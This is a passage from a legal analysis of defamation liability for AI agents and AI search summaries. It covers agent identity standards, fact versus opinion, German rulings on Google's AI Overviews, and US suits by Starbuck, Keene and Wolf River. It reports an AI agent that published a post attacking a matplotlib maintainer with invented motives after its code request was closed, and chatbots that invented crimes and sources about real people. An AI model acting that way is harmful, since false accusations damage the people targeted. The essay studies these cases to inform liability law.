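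The most prominent US government effort comes from NIST, the national standards agency. On 5 February 2026, six days before the attack on Shambaugh, it released a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes that NIST build a demonstration with commercially available technology and publish a practical guide. The part most relevant to liability, described in Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, is logging that would connect an action to a particular agent and then to the human authority that gave it permission. The project would adapt existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a program use an account with limited permissions and without the owner's password.

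The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November conference talk by one of its writers (Galluzzo, 2026). But Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* describes the project as aimed at "enterprise settings". A company that gives agents to its staff has good reasons to know what each agent did. A hobbyist running OpenClaw on a rented server has no security department and no obligation to follow a NIST guide, so the standards will help people like Falk only if hosts or lawmakers adopt them for the open web.

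Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a legal article that proposes a more demanding scheme. The article tests five liability doctrines and finds that all of them fail when nobody can identify an agent's developer or deployer. It proposes registration, proof of identity, financial responsibility and a way to suspend an agent, based on the rules for aircraft, ships, drones and trucks. Under this scheme, Falk would have something like a registration number to report.

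### Objections

Anonymity protects people with good reasons to hide. An employee might use an agent to publish evidence that a builder has been falsifying safety tests, and the builder could use a public register of operators to identify and dismiss them. A number-plate system would partly solve this, because the public would see a registration and the name behind it would come out only if a court ordered it. Shambaugh used a milder version when he let the matplotlib operator reply anonymously but asked for proof of control, a unique key posted from one of the agent's accounts. A register of names is still a risk, because someone may steal it or a hostile government may demand it. Courts would have to apply tests like the one in *Dendrite* strictly, or companies would file weak claims just to learn who their critics are.

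Identity rules also miss people who ignore them, such as a determined stalker who won't register his agent. AI Frontiers, which supports agent IDs, acknowledges that malicious operators may cover their tracks and that some AI systems might eventually run without any human behind them. But the matplotlib operator did not hide that an agent ran the account, and might well have registered it if GitHub had asked. These rules would work best on careless people, who may cause much of the harm.

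Strict liability, which would make operators pay for every false accusation regardless of care, is the weakest part of the case. If the operator whose agent wrote about Falk read each draft and checked it against the county's website, and the website wrongly listed her certificate as invalid, he would owe the same damages as someone who never looked. Checking would still save him money over time, because he would probably publish fewer falsehoods, but he might reasonably stop writing about local engineers altogether. The US Supreme Court has also held since 1974 that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault, at least on matters of public concern, which almost certainly include the safety certificate for a public footbridge.

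A better rule would presume that an operator was negligent if he let an agent post about a named person without reading the text first, and leave him to prove otherwise. A careful operator could use his notes to rebut the presumption. The rule would also give operators a reason to keep their logs, which they may now be better off deleting. It might face a constitutional challenge of its own, since claimants normally have to prove fault.

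Finally, many operators could not pay damages. A student who runs an agent for fun may have no savings, and Falk's legal costs could easily exceed anything she recovered from him. Compulsory insurance would help, as it does with cars, but only for operators who buy it. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* considers no-fault compensation alongside ordinary liability and legal immunity for companies that take precautions. A fund that developers or hosts paid into could compensate Falk even if nobody ever found the operator, though she would still need someone to take down the post.

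## Whether an agent's post is a published statement of fact

Even if Nora Falk learns the operator's name, she has no defamation claim unless the accusation of forgery reached other people and they would have understood it as fact. People arguing about chatbots often treat these two requirements as one, because a warning on the screen or a sceptical user seems relevant to both. Anyone can read an agent's post, so publication is easy to show, but whether readers would take the post as fact still depends on the wording.

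### Who saw the text

A developer whose chatbot makes a false accusation can argue that only the user who asked for it saw it. On this view, the chatbot is closer to a drafting tool than to a newspaper, and the user becomes the publisher by passing the text on. OpenAI argued in the Walters case that nothing had been published, but that is doubtful even for a private chat, because one reader is enough for publication. The small audience is a more persuasive argument about harm, since an accusation may do the target no damage if its only reader checks it.

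A search summary reaches more people, but it can be hard to prove what they saw. In a trademark case about Google's AI search features, the German regional court LG Berlin II (2026) noted that Google generates the text afresh for every query, so a second search may not produce the same answer. A target therefore needs a copy made at the time. In *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, the German lawyer Pfitzer (2026) advises people to keep screenshots that show the search terms, date and time.

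An agent's post has a fixed address and shows every visitor the same words. Nobody has to ask for the text, so a defendant cannot say that only the person who asked saw it. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh linked its post from the closed code request, where other contributors would see it. One of the lessons listed in its second post was that blog posts create "permanent documentation of bad behavior", as quoted on The Shamblog. People then argued about the accusation across the internet, so no defendant could seriously deny that it reached readers.

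US defamation law covers careless as well as deliberate communication, so the operator could be found to have published the post even though he never decided to post those words. Someone who leaves a defamatory letter open on a shared desk can be liable for publishing it to a colleague who reads it. An operator who gives an agent a website and asks for frequent posts has done much more to bring about publication. His ignorance of the text matters more when a court considers whether he was at fault.

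### Fact and opinion in the matplotlib post

The US Supreme Court set the main test for opinion in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), a case about a sports column implying that a high school wrestling coach had lied under oath. The court refused to protect a statement just because the writer calls it an opinion. An opinion can support a defamation claim if it implies that the writer knows damaging facts that readers do not. For example, "I think he is a liar" suggests that the writer knows of a lie. An opinion that states the facts behind it is usually protected, because readers can judge it for themselves. It can lose that protection if those facts are wrong or leave out something important.

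Eight short extracts from the first post, all available on The Shamblog, show how the test would work. The claims about Shambaugh's motives are false, but falsity alone does not make them defamatory.

| Extract | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I just had my first pull request to matplotlib closed" | True | GitHub's record shows the closure |
| "Not because the code was bad" | True | The closure rested on who could take the task; the maintainers rejected the speedup only later |
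| Shambaugh "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" | Checkable, and false in part | The project, not Shambaugh alone, required a human who understood the change, and it had set this task aside for newcomers |
| "He hid comments from other bots" | Checkable, truth unclear | GitHub's records could settle it, but hiding comments is ordinary moderation and would harm few reputations |
| "It threatened him" | Opinion | A wrong guess at a motive, introduced with "Here's what I think actually happened" |
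| "what's my value?" | Opinion | An invented thought that the agent put in quotation marks |
| "It's insecurity, plain and simple" | Opinion | The same guess in more confident words |
| "gatekeepers like Scott Shambaugh" acting out of "prejudice" | Opinion | A harsh label for a rule that readers could look up |

The invented thought appeared in quotation marks, which readers normally take to mean that someone used those words. A made-up quotation can be defamatory if it makes the person look worse than what they really said. But the post introduced this one with the words "made him wonder", referring to the code, and few readers would think the agent had a record of Shambaugh's private thoughts, so it looks more like a dramatised guess.

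US courts are generally reluctant to impose liability for guesses of this kind. In 1993 Judge Richard Posner wrote for a federal appeals court that a writer who is plainly offering a theory or surmise, and does not claim to have verifiable facts, is not liable for it. The agent based its theory on the closed request and Shambaugh's record of contributions, both public. Anyone who followed the link to the request could see the reason he gave for closing it.

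Shambaugh's lawyer could answer that the basis was incomplete. Shambaugh wrote that the post ignored context and presented invented details as truth, and under *Milkovich* an opinion based on missing or false facts can still support a claim. Rathbun's second post also dropped the cautious introduction and described someone who blocks a valid contribution "because they're threatened by AI", which sounds more like a statement of fact than a guess. A claim about motive can sometimes be proved, since courts decide what people were thinking in fraud cases, for instance.

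Even so, a US claim based on these extracts would be weak whether or not anyone was at fault, because the most hurtful sentences are opinions and the checkable ones are either true or mostly harmless. A stronger claim would have to rest on the invented details, and at least one of them would have to accuse Shambaugh of something more serious than poor judgement. A false accusation that he had taken someone else's code might be serious enough, but a false benchmark figure would not be. A writer may speculate cruelly and wrongly about a stranger's insecurity without breaking the law, and it makes little difference if the writer is software.

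Falk has a much stronger case, because the accusation of forgery can be checked and directly concerns her honesty as an engineer. If the agent had written only that she "seems like someone who would cut corners", her case would depend on whether readers thought the agent was relying on something undisclosed in the county's records. Readers of an agent's post could easily think so, because they may assume that software has searched more documents than they could.

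### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop showing false claims about two publishing companies in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results. The judgment, LG München I (2026), is useful beyond search engines because the court closely examined when AI text becomes a company's own statement.

One claimant was a publishing house with twelve imprints and an online shop, and the other was a company it owned. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". On 20 January, a search for the name with that word produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. The overview also linked the publishers to other businesses and to "subscription traps", and it included advice not to pay unjustified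 demands. A search six days later produced a different text, which also mentioned unexpected bills after supposed phone calls. Both texts cited a law firm's warning, which concerned another business and did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still returned a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. At some point before the judgment, the overview changed to include a statement that the publisher should not be confused with the dubious business.

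Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information. It relied on two earlier decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which held that operators of search engines and autocomplete functions need to act only after someone tells them about a violation. Google also argued that users could see the links and knew they should check AI text before trusting it.

The Munich court rejected this because the overview had its own wording and structure, from the opening "Yes" to the advice at the end. More importantly, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms that produced those claims. The federal court had protected search engines partly because the internet would be unusable without them, but the Munich judges thought people could manage well without the overviews. Google cannot investigate every website it links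 to, but it can compare its own summary with the pages it cites.

The judges also considered how Google's position would affect the publishers, who could not sue the cited websites because those sites had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to correct a false claim that took some work to disprove. The court said a duty to check might begin only after a complaint, but it didn't have to decide this because the publishers had complained twice.

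In discussing the links, the court compared the overview to the front page of a newspaper. Many people read only the headline, so a publisher is responsible for a headline that makes a complete statement on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. The court added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone treated them as unreliable and read all the sources. A company that offers the feature to save people time will find this argument hard to rebut.

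The ruling differs most from US law in its treatment of opinion. The court classed the remark about dubious practices as mainly an opinion but still banned it. German courts weigh an opinion against the target's reputation, and this one rested on a connection that did not exist. The judges also gave it less weight because an algorithm produced it and it did not express anyone's conviction. Google's interest in showing it was mainly commercial. Google also had to produce evidence that the damaging factual claims were true, and complaints by unknown customers on review sites were not enough.

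The court rejected some of the publishers' requests. It refused to ban a claim that they worked with a debt collection company, because the claim was not damaging enough to make Google prove it was true and the publishers had offered no evidence that it was false. It also refused to ban a sentence that appeared in neither overview and was at most a conclusion readers might draw.

Each breach of the order can cost Google up to €250,000 or put its managers in detention for up to six months. The judges declined to limit the order to Germany. They did not think the changed overview had solved the problem, because Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its system would generate the same claims again. The order is a preliminary injunction, so the publishers did not have to prove fault, but they received no damages.

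Google said on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The company told a technology news site that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* points out that this does not explain what separates the unusual answer from the ordinary ones. It is unclear whether a higher court has ruled since.

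### German decisions that bear on an agent's post

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood in the Munich case ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Four days after that judgment, the Berlin court took a different view of similar technology. A perfume company had sued Google because Google's AI answers named cheaper "scent twins" of the company's branded perfumes and linked to the sellers. The court held that users would see the answers as a search format based on other people's websites, and that Google was not using the trademarks in its own advertising.

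Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) argues that the Berlin approach better fits how AI search works in practice. The law firm fears that making providers liable for every generated sentence would lead them to restrict their systems too much. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) finds the Berlin and Munich decisions easier to reconcile, because the Berlin texts stayed close to the search results and supported each statement with a link, whereas the Munich overview added accusations that were not in its sources. That seems the better reading, especially since one case was about trademarks and the other about reputation.

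An agent's blog post would probably count as somebody's own statement under either approach. The post about Falk appears on a blog under an account name, not in a list or summary of search results, and readers have no reason to think that the words belong to another website. The agent, or separate software, could easily compare the accusation with the county's records before posting, much as the Munich court expected Google to compare its overview with the cited pages.

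The closest decision to a ruling on an agent's post is LG Hamburg (2025), an interim order of 23 September. In August 2025, the public account of the chatbot Grok on the social network X replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly relied heavily on state funding. A German association denied receiving any such money, directly or indirectly. The court held that the company running the account was responsible for the post because it had adopted the statements by presenting them on that account. The court also doubted that AI authorship would make readers take the post less seriously. Grok described its statements as based on facts, so readers would probably give them more weight.

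That reasoning fits an operator who runs a blog through an agent, and it suggests that labelling the author as an AI would not protect him. But the court issued its three-page order without a hearing, and the company offered no evidence that the funding claim was true. A user had also prompted the reply, whereas an operator whose agent chooses its own subject has even less reason to blame someone else. A court might still hesitate to say that a hobbyist "presented" words he had never seen.

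Shambaugh would also have a somewhat better chance under German law than under US law, though he could still lose. According to LG München I, a claim about what someone was thinking or feeling can count as factual, but a conclusion that readers can recognise as a guess is normally an opinion. The phrase "Here's what I think" would therefore help the operator in Munich too. The court would then weigh that opinion against Shambaugh's reputation. The closed request was real, which helps the operator, but his case is weaker because nobody had formed the opinion. He could try to regain full free-speech protection by saying that he agreed with the post, but he would then struggle to present himself as a bystander.

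### Repetition by chatbots and search tools

A post that does little harm on its original blog can do more harm once other software summarises it. Adding "according to a blog" does not normally excuse whoever repeats a libel. Most US states treat a web page as published only once, so the time limit for suing does not restart with each visit. That rule fits AI answers poorly because each new answer can be a separate publication.

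A chatbot's summary can also sound more like a statement of fact than the original post. Suppose a recruiter asks a chatbot about Shambaugh and it replies that he rejects good code because AI threatens him. The agent presented this as its own theory and linked to the evidence, but the chatbot omits both, so the claim sounds like a fact about his character. A careful answer would report that an AI agent made the accusation after he closed its request, and that the claim about his motives was false. This would repeat the allegation without giving the recruiter a reason to believe it.

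In the United States, the first publisher of a statement can also be liable for repetition that they could reasonably have expected. An operator who puts a post on the open web should expect search engines to index it and, by now, should probably expect chatbots to read it. It would be harder to hold the operator responsible for details that a chatbot added.

Shambaugh's fear about hiring software raises the question of whether a statement is published if only a program reads it. Defamation law has always treated publication as communication to a person. That requirement is met if a recruiter learns of the accusation through a chatbot. But a screening program could read the post and lower an applicant's score without showing the text to anyone, costing the applicant the job. A court could treat the program as the employer's way of reading, much as it treats an employee who opens the post.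 Until one does, the applicant might have a stronger claim under employment or data protection law.

### Correction and erasure under European law

European claimants do not have to prove actual malice. If Falk sought an order in Germany to stop the accusation, the operator would have to provide evidence that she had forged the certificate. She might get that order quickly, as a doctor did in a case Pfitzer describes. Google's AI Mode, which writes full answers to searches, had confused the doctor with another former university professor and attributed that man's criminal conviction to him. A colleague alerted the doctor on 28 August 2026, and Google declined to act on his complaint that day. On 24 September a court in Aachen banned the statements. The court remarked that Google could have discovered the mistake by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI.

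Individuals can also use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which did not cover the Munich publishers because it protects only natural persons, not companies. Under the GDPR, Falk could ask whoever controls the data to correct inaccurate information about her, or to erase information they have no lawful reason to keep. The controller normally has a month to respond. If it refuses, she can complain to a data protection authority for free or go to court. She could also claim compensation, including for distress, unless the controller proves that it was not responsible in any way for what caused the damage.

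The operator would probably be a controller under the GDPR because he decides what the agent is for and how it uses personal data. The GDPR exempts purely household activities, but a blog that anyone can read goes beyond them. The operator could still rely on freedom of expression. The right to have inaccurate data corrected is of limited use against an opinion, so it would help Falk more than someone in Shambaugh's position. If Falk cannot find the operator, she can ask a search engine to remove the link from the results for her name. The EU's highest court held in 2022 that a search engine must do so if the person shows that the information is manifestly inaccurate, and that the person does not have to win a case against the website first.

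These rights work less well against a trained model, because it stores what it learned as billions of numerical weights, not in a file on Falk that someone could correct. It may also produce a false accusation that was never in its training data. Retraining it for one person would be very expensive and might not remove the error. The developer can more easily filter what the model says about her or stop it from using a particular web page. The changed overview in the Munich case suggests that such corrections are possible, but the Aachen doctor found similar false texts when he added other search terms. Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model already downloaded.

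Erasing an agent's post is simpler. The accusation is ordinary text on a website, perhaps with a second copy in the agent's memory file, and the operator can delete both. The operator should also check for other copies. Rathbun mentioned saving a post in two folders so that it would work with two kinds of website software, and GitHub normally keeps earlier versions of deleted files. If the operator deletes the page but not the copy in memory, the agent may write the accusation again.

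### What would settle the question for agents

The Munich appeal could show whether higher German courts accept that AI output is the company's own statement whenever it goes beyond its sources. A clear ruling would still leave some doubt about agents, because Google wrote the overview, displayed it and profited from it, whereas an agent's operator may have used another company's model and earned nothing.

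To settle this question in the United States, a court would need to rule on a public post that no person had read before it was published. The most useful case would involve a private individual, a specific accusation that records can disprove, and evidence that customers or neighbours read it. The parties could then argue about whether readers trust text they know an AI wrote, and surveys could help answer that. Falk's case would therefore be a good test. Shambaugh's would be a poor one because a judge could dismiss it on the ground that the worst sentences are opinions, without addressing agents at all.

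## Whose knowledge counts when no person chose the words

Even if a court accepts that the false accusation of forgery reached Nora Falk's neighbours and that they would have read it as fact, she still has to show that somebody was at fault. This is the hardest element to prove against the people behind an AI agent. The law does not treat the model as having a state of mind, the operator may never have seen the accusation, and the model developer's employees have probably never heard of Falk.

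Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* lists arguments open to AI companies, including that a model's inventions do not result from human choice and so cannot meet the actual malice standard. That argument is strong for a single error that nobody knew about, but much weaker once somebody has complained. Recent lawsuits against Google focus on what happens after a complaint.

### Knowledge has to belong to a person

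A court can judge carelessness from what the defendant did, but actual malice depends on what the defendant knew or doubted. Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights* explains that a public figure must also prove actual malice with "clear and convincing" evidence. That is a higher standard than the ordinary civil one of more likely than not.

A claimant who relies on an organisation's knowledge that a statement was false has to show that the people responsible for publishing it had that knowledge. The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the US Supreme Court created the actual malice standard. The newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors, and news stories in its own files contradicted some of them. The court held that the stories did not show that the staff who accepted the advertisement knew it was wrong.

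An agent's workspace is a similar set of files. Falk's lawyers might discover that the agent had downloaded the county's register, which listed her certificate as valid, an hour before it posted the accusation. On the reasoning in *Sullivan*, an operator who never opened the register did not know what it contained. The download would still be excellent evidence of carelessness, because checking the accusation against a document already on the machine would have caught the error.

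The rule makes large companies harder to sue than individuals, because one team may receive complaints while others train the model and run the product. A hobbyist runs his agent himself, so a complaint that reaches him has reached the person responsible.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck is a filmmaker and conservative activist known for campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. He sued Google in Delaware on 22 October 2025, about two months after settling a similar dispute with Meta.

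Starbuck (2025) bases his claim in *Complaint* on 22 statements that Google's Gemini model and a related chatbot, Gemma, allegedly generated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Most falsely accused him of sexual offences or other crimes, and several falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The chatbots cited nonexistent news articles to support these claims, attributing some to real journalists. Google has not argued that any of the statements are true.

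By Starbuck's account, Google had plenty of warning. In December 2023 he found that Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day to ask for details by email. He complained on X again in February 2024, and a senior director working on Bard then followed his account. Two days after the post, the employee told him she had been unable to help and had resigned. His lawyers wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal support team confirmed receipt. The earliest of the 22 statements came two days after the second letter.

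Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not identified who read the statements, had not alleged facts showing actual malice, and had not alleged the kind of damage required in Tennessee, where he lives. It also argued that he had "himself elicited at least some" of the answers. Mind Matters (2025), which quotes this argument, objects that it blames the target for asking. Google has a point about any answer that only Starbuck saw, because a statement has to reach someone else to be defamatory. But he also described a woman who asked him about accusations that a member of her mothers' group had found in an AI-generated biography, and a stranger who believed he had been at the Capitol.

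On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). The decision only allows Starbuck to proceed to discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses. Adams had to accept his allegations as true for the time being, and expressly did not endorse them. Delaware also sets a very low bar for complaints, which the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) calls "unusually permissive". Its courts let a complaint survive if success is possible, whereas federal courts require it to be plausible.

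Much of the opinion follows from that low bar. Google relied on its warnings to users, but the complaint did not mention them and the judge had no evidence of which users had seen what, so she left the question for later. Neither side had given her the lawyers' letters, so she did not know which false statements they identified, if any. She reasoned that the letters might have listed the same accusations, reached the people who police Gemini's output, and led to no action. Starbuck's fear that somebody might attack him or his family was enough to allege damage, even under Tennessee law.

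Google also argued that a letter to its legal department was not notice to the engineers who run its models. Adams would not assume that the lawyers had no responsibility for the output, since managing such a system is "certainly a team effort". This seems right, because otherwise a company could avoid knowing about a falsehood by not forwarding its lawyers' mail to its engineers. But Starbuck will eventually have to identify particular people and prove what they knew.

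The age of the earlier complaints may also weaken Starbuck's case. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the suit as one about Bard, but all 22 statements date from after Google had replaced Bard with Gemini. The posts on X concerned different falsehoods from an older product. The judge allowed them as possible evidence because Google had merged the two systems, which might share a design flaw. The posts would be much more persuasive if people at Google had seen them and then kept working on the later models.

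### A chatbot's statements about its maker

Starbuck's most unusual evidence is Gemini's own output. He alleges that in September 2025 Gemini generated a statement that its falsehoods came from "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disagreed with politically. Other output stated that 2,843,917 people had received false information about him and that Google had ignored Gemini's attempts to report the problem.

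If the chatbot's account of its own design were accurate, it would prove more than recklessness. Adams called the theory "sensational" but declined to reject it before discovery. She thought the system might be able to review its own design and might have reported the result correctly. Google argued that Starbuck wanted the court to believe the chatbot only when its statements helped him. Adams replied that she would have to assume the AI's statements were never true to reject this one at this stage.

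That is a fair answer to a motion to dismiss, but the theory is unlikely to succeed at trial without other evidence. A language model in a conversation normally has access to the conversation, its instructions and whatever documents or tools its developer has connected. It cannot consult Google's server records or executives' discussions unless someone has provided them. Even if engineers had trained a bias into Gemini, the model would not necessarily be able to trace the source. When a user asks why it generated a falsehood, it can generate a false motive just as it generated the false crime. The exact number of users it gave does not make its explanation more reliable, because it also gave exact titles for articles that do not exist.

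Starbuck's own complaint contains a counterexample. In 2023 he asked Bard whether it had ever lied about him. Bard's answer said in part that Google had acknowledged the error and apologised to him, which he says never happened. He is relying on one chatbot's account of Google's conduct, although his complaint says another chatbot made up such an account. In 2025 Gemma retracted an accusation of sexual abuse, then attributed different accusations to the same invented women. A retraction from such a system is weak evidence even about its own previous answer.

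Gemini's statement could still guide the search for evidence. Google's records could show how many people received answers about Starbuck, and internal messages could show whether anyone wanted those answers to be hostile. If these documents revealed a plot, Starbuck would not need the chatbot's account of it. Experts could also ask Gemini neutral and leading questions about other people, including some it has never defamed. If it generated the same story about a political plot for them, the story would be worthless as evidence about Starbuck.

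The same caution applies to an agent's explanation of its own behaviour. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, for instance, gave a confused account of its operator's instructions. An interaction log may include such commentary alongside the operator's messages. The messages are better evidence of what the operator knew, because the commentary mostly reflects what the model tends to write.

### Keene v. Google

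James Keene, an author and television producer, has a stronger argument about notice. He pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and was sentenced to ten years in prison. While there, he agreed to help the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer in exchange for a pardon. A court later expunged his conviction. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews falsely described him in May and June 2025 as serving a life sentence, in one case for murder. The summaries may have confused him with the man he informed on. They cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the claims.

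Keene complained on 27 May, on 31 May and after 27 June. He alleges that Google apologised each time and called the statements errors made by its AI. If so, he need not argue that someone at Google should have realised the statements were false, because someone there had already agreed that they were. Google could still reply that the employee who apologised had no control over the overviews.

On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let Keene proceed with his claims over three of the four overviews. The fourth stated that Keene had been convicted of drug trafficking, which was much closer to the truth. Google had relied on its notice that overviews "may include mistakes", an argument it repeated in a January reply brief reported in Law360's *Google* (2026). Durkin would not consider the notice yet because Keene's lawyer had run searches that did not display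 one. He also distinguished the Walters case, in which the journalist had several signs that the answer was wrong. Someone who looks up Keene's net worth on Google wants a fact and has little reason to doubt the result.

Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he now alleges the false statements continued until late September 2026. An overview dated 15 June 2026 said he was serving a life sentence in a North Carolina town, and an overview from the previous summer had named the same town in almost the same words. Some of the other new statements exaggerate his real drug record, and Google may argue that they are substantially true, although he says he never sold guns.

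Bot Mutiny adds that Keene is a limited public figure and so must prove actual malice. He argues that seventeen months without an effective correction are enough to prove it. The amount he wants is unclear, since the complaint gives $2.5 million on its first page and what appears to be $250 million later. The court record showed no response from Google as of mid-October.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

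A complaint to Google would have come too late to prevent the first losses at Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. Former customers then explained that they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The attorney general had never sued the company. Wolf River and four of its officers sued Google in March 2025, alleging that none of the sources Google cited contained the accusation.

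If Google became responsible only after a complaint, Wolf River would recover nothing for contracts it lost before it knew about the problem. But Wolf River, a regional contractor, is probably a private figure, so it should have to prove only negligence. It can argue that a careful company would check each summary against the cited pages before displaying it. Unlike Mark Walters, Wolf River also had customers who apparently believed the falsehood and took their business elsewhere.

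According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Google moved the case from state to federal court, and Wolf River asked in July 2025 to have it sent back. It is unclear whether a court has since ruled on fault.

### What a complaint has to identify

A complaint alerts the defendant to an error, but the defendant can still dispute which error it knew about. In *Walters*, general awareness that ChatGPT made things up was not enough for actual malice. Starbuck's complaints were more specific because they concerned one man. But the accusations kept changing, and Google could not have learned from anything it read in July that in October a model would invent a shooting.

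Google could have taken broader precautions, such as blocking any claim that Starbuck had committed a crime unless the system could find a real source for it. A court will have to decide whether a company that knows its model keeps falsely accusing one person of crimes also knows that the next accusation is probably false. There is a good argument that it does, because anyone who knew that every previous accusation was made up would expect the next one to be made up too. However, the company might respond by blocking accurate reports about that person as well.

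Most of this difficulty disappears in Keene's case if Google really did generate the same false claim again a year after apologising for it. The difficulty doesn't arise at all with an agent's blog post, because the words and the web address stay the same. Once Falk has pointed to the sentence and supplied the county's records, the operator cannot say he was waiting to see what the model would write next.

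Falk's complaint should therefore quote the accusation, give the page's address, explain why the accusation is false and attach the certificate. A bare denial would help less, since people also deny true accusations. US courts also don't generally treat a denial as proof that a publisher doubted its story. She should also try to reach a person, since the agent may be the only one reading the blog's email.

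### An operator's knowledge over time

An operator who writes an agent's instructions knows what he wants it to do but usually not whom it will write about. An instruction to cover local building projects is not evidence that he doubted what the agent would say about Falk. He may still be careless if he also gives the agent a public blog and no review gate. An order to accuse Falk of something, whatever the records show, would be very different, because the operator would have chosen the target and the charge himself. It would not matter that the model supplied the sentences.

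The main evidence of what the operator knew when the post went up is what he had seen by then. If he read the draft, a court can ask whether it contained anything that should have worried him, such as a serious charge without a source. Adams notes that courts may infer actual malice from a story so improbable that only a reckless person would circulate it, or from a motive to harm the target. If the operator was asleep, neither is much evidence of his state of mind, because he had not seen the story and so could not have doubted it.

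After a complaint arrives, the operator can no longer convincingly plead ignorance. He may need an hour or a day to check the records, and he does not become liable for knowing falsehood as soon as he receives the complaint. Courts disagree about how much a later refusal to retract reveals about his state of mind when the post first appeared, so Falk would do better to rely on the operator's continued publication of the post after the complaint.

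The matplotlib episode shows how imprecise notice can be. The operator's advice to the agent to act more professionally suggests they knew people were angry, but not that they knew a particular claim about Shambaugh was false. If the operator read the agent's apology, which corrected the main claim, and left the first post online, the apology would be the best evidence of notice. This would matter even if nobody had directed the attack, which Shambaugh thinks is more likely.

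### Four hypothetical operators

The table applies both fault standards to four versions of the footbridge case. The last column covers the situation where Falk had campaigned publicly for the bridge and counts as a public figure.

| Operator | What he did | Negligence | Actual malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed it | Told the agent to accuse Falk of forgery although he had no evidence | Yes | Yes, if he knew the charge was false or seriously doubted it, which his having made it up would tend to prove |
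| Approved it | Read the draft and posted it without checking the county's records | Probably | Only if something made him doubt it, such as an accusation with no source |
| Ignored it | Let the agent post unread, then read Falk's complaint and records and did nothing | Probably from the start, and almost certainly after the complaint | Not when the post went up, but probably once he had read the complaint |
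| Could not have known | Required approval for every post, but a hidden software fault let one through; he deleted it when he found out | Probably not | No |

The operator who directed the post may have a defence to actual malice if he sincerely believed a friend who told him that Falk was a forger, though he would still look careless for not checking. The operator who could not have known would lose his defence if he discovered the post and left it up, or if the same fault had let earlier posts through and he had not fixed it.

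### Whether the law rewards not looking

These results give operators an incentive not to read what their agents publish. An operator who reads every draft may notice a weak accusation, hesitate and post it anyway, leaving a record of his doubts. An operator who never looks at the blog has no doubts for a public figure to prove, so he may be less likely to be held liable despite taking less care.

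The law of recklessness removes part of that advantage. Courts treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as actual malice, so an operator gains nothing by leaving Falk's email unopened because he suspects she is right. The same would be true if he told the agent to delete complaints without showing them to him. But the US Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that failure to investigate is not enough without serious doubts about the statement. An operator who starts an agent and forgets about it has not deliberately avoided learning whether a particular statement is true.

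A public figure could try to get round this by citing one of the court's own examples of recklessness, a story based entirely on an unverified anonymous telephone call. An operator who lets software known for inventing facts publish accusations the operator hasn't read is arguably relying on a source that is just as unreliable. But an editor who prints an anonymous tip has heard it and can see that it needs checking. A court that follows *Walters* would probably want evidence that the operator doubted the accusation itself, although it might be more receptive if the same agent had already defamed several other people.

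A negligence standard works better, because failing to look is itself careless. When the target is a private person, it removes most, but not all, of the operator's reward for not looking. In disputes over matters of public concern, US claimants who prove only negligence can recover for actual harm but not presumed or punitive damages. If Falk could not show that she had lost work or suffered in some other way, the operator's inattention might save him a good deal of money.

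A duty to monitor would close more of the gap. An operator who lets an agent write about named people could be required to read its posts regularly, keep a contact address that a person checks, and investigate specific complaints promptly. For a blog with a few posts a day, this might take ten minutes. Breaching the duty would be good evidence of negligence, but in the United States a public figure would still have to prove actual malice. A senator falsely accused in a post the operator had not read might therefore have no claim for damages until someone told the operator.

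The duty should also not require an operator to delete every post that someone complains about. Otherwise, a builder who had forged a certificate could get an accurate report removed with one threatening email, because a hobbyist has little reason to risk a lawsuit over a post he did not write. Falk can supply records that show the accusation is false, and the operator should have to compare them with the post. If the dishonest builder sends only a denial, the operator should be free to check his sources and leave the report online.

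## Whether attacks come from the model or from its instructions

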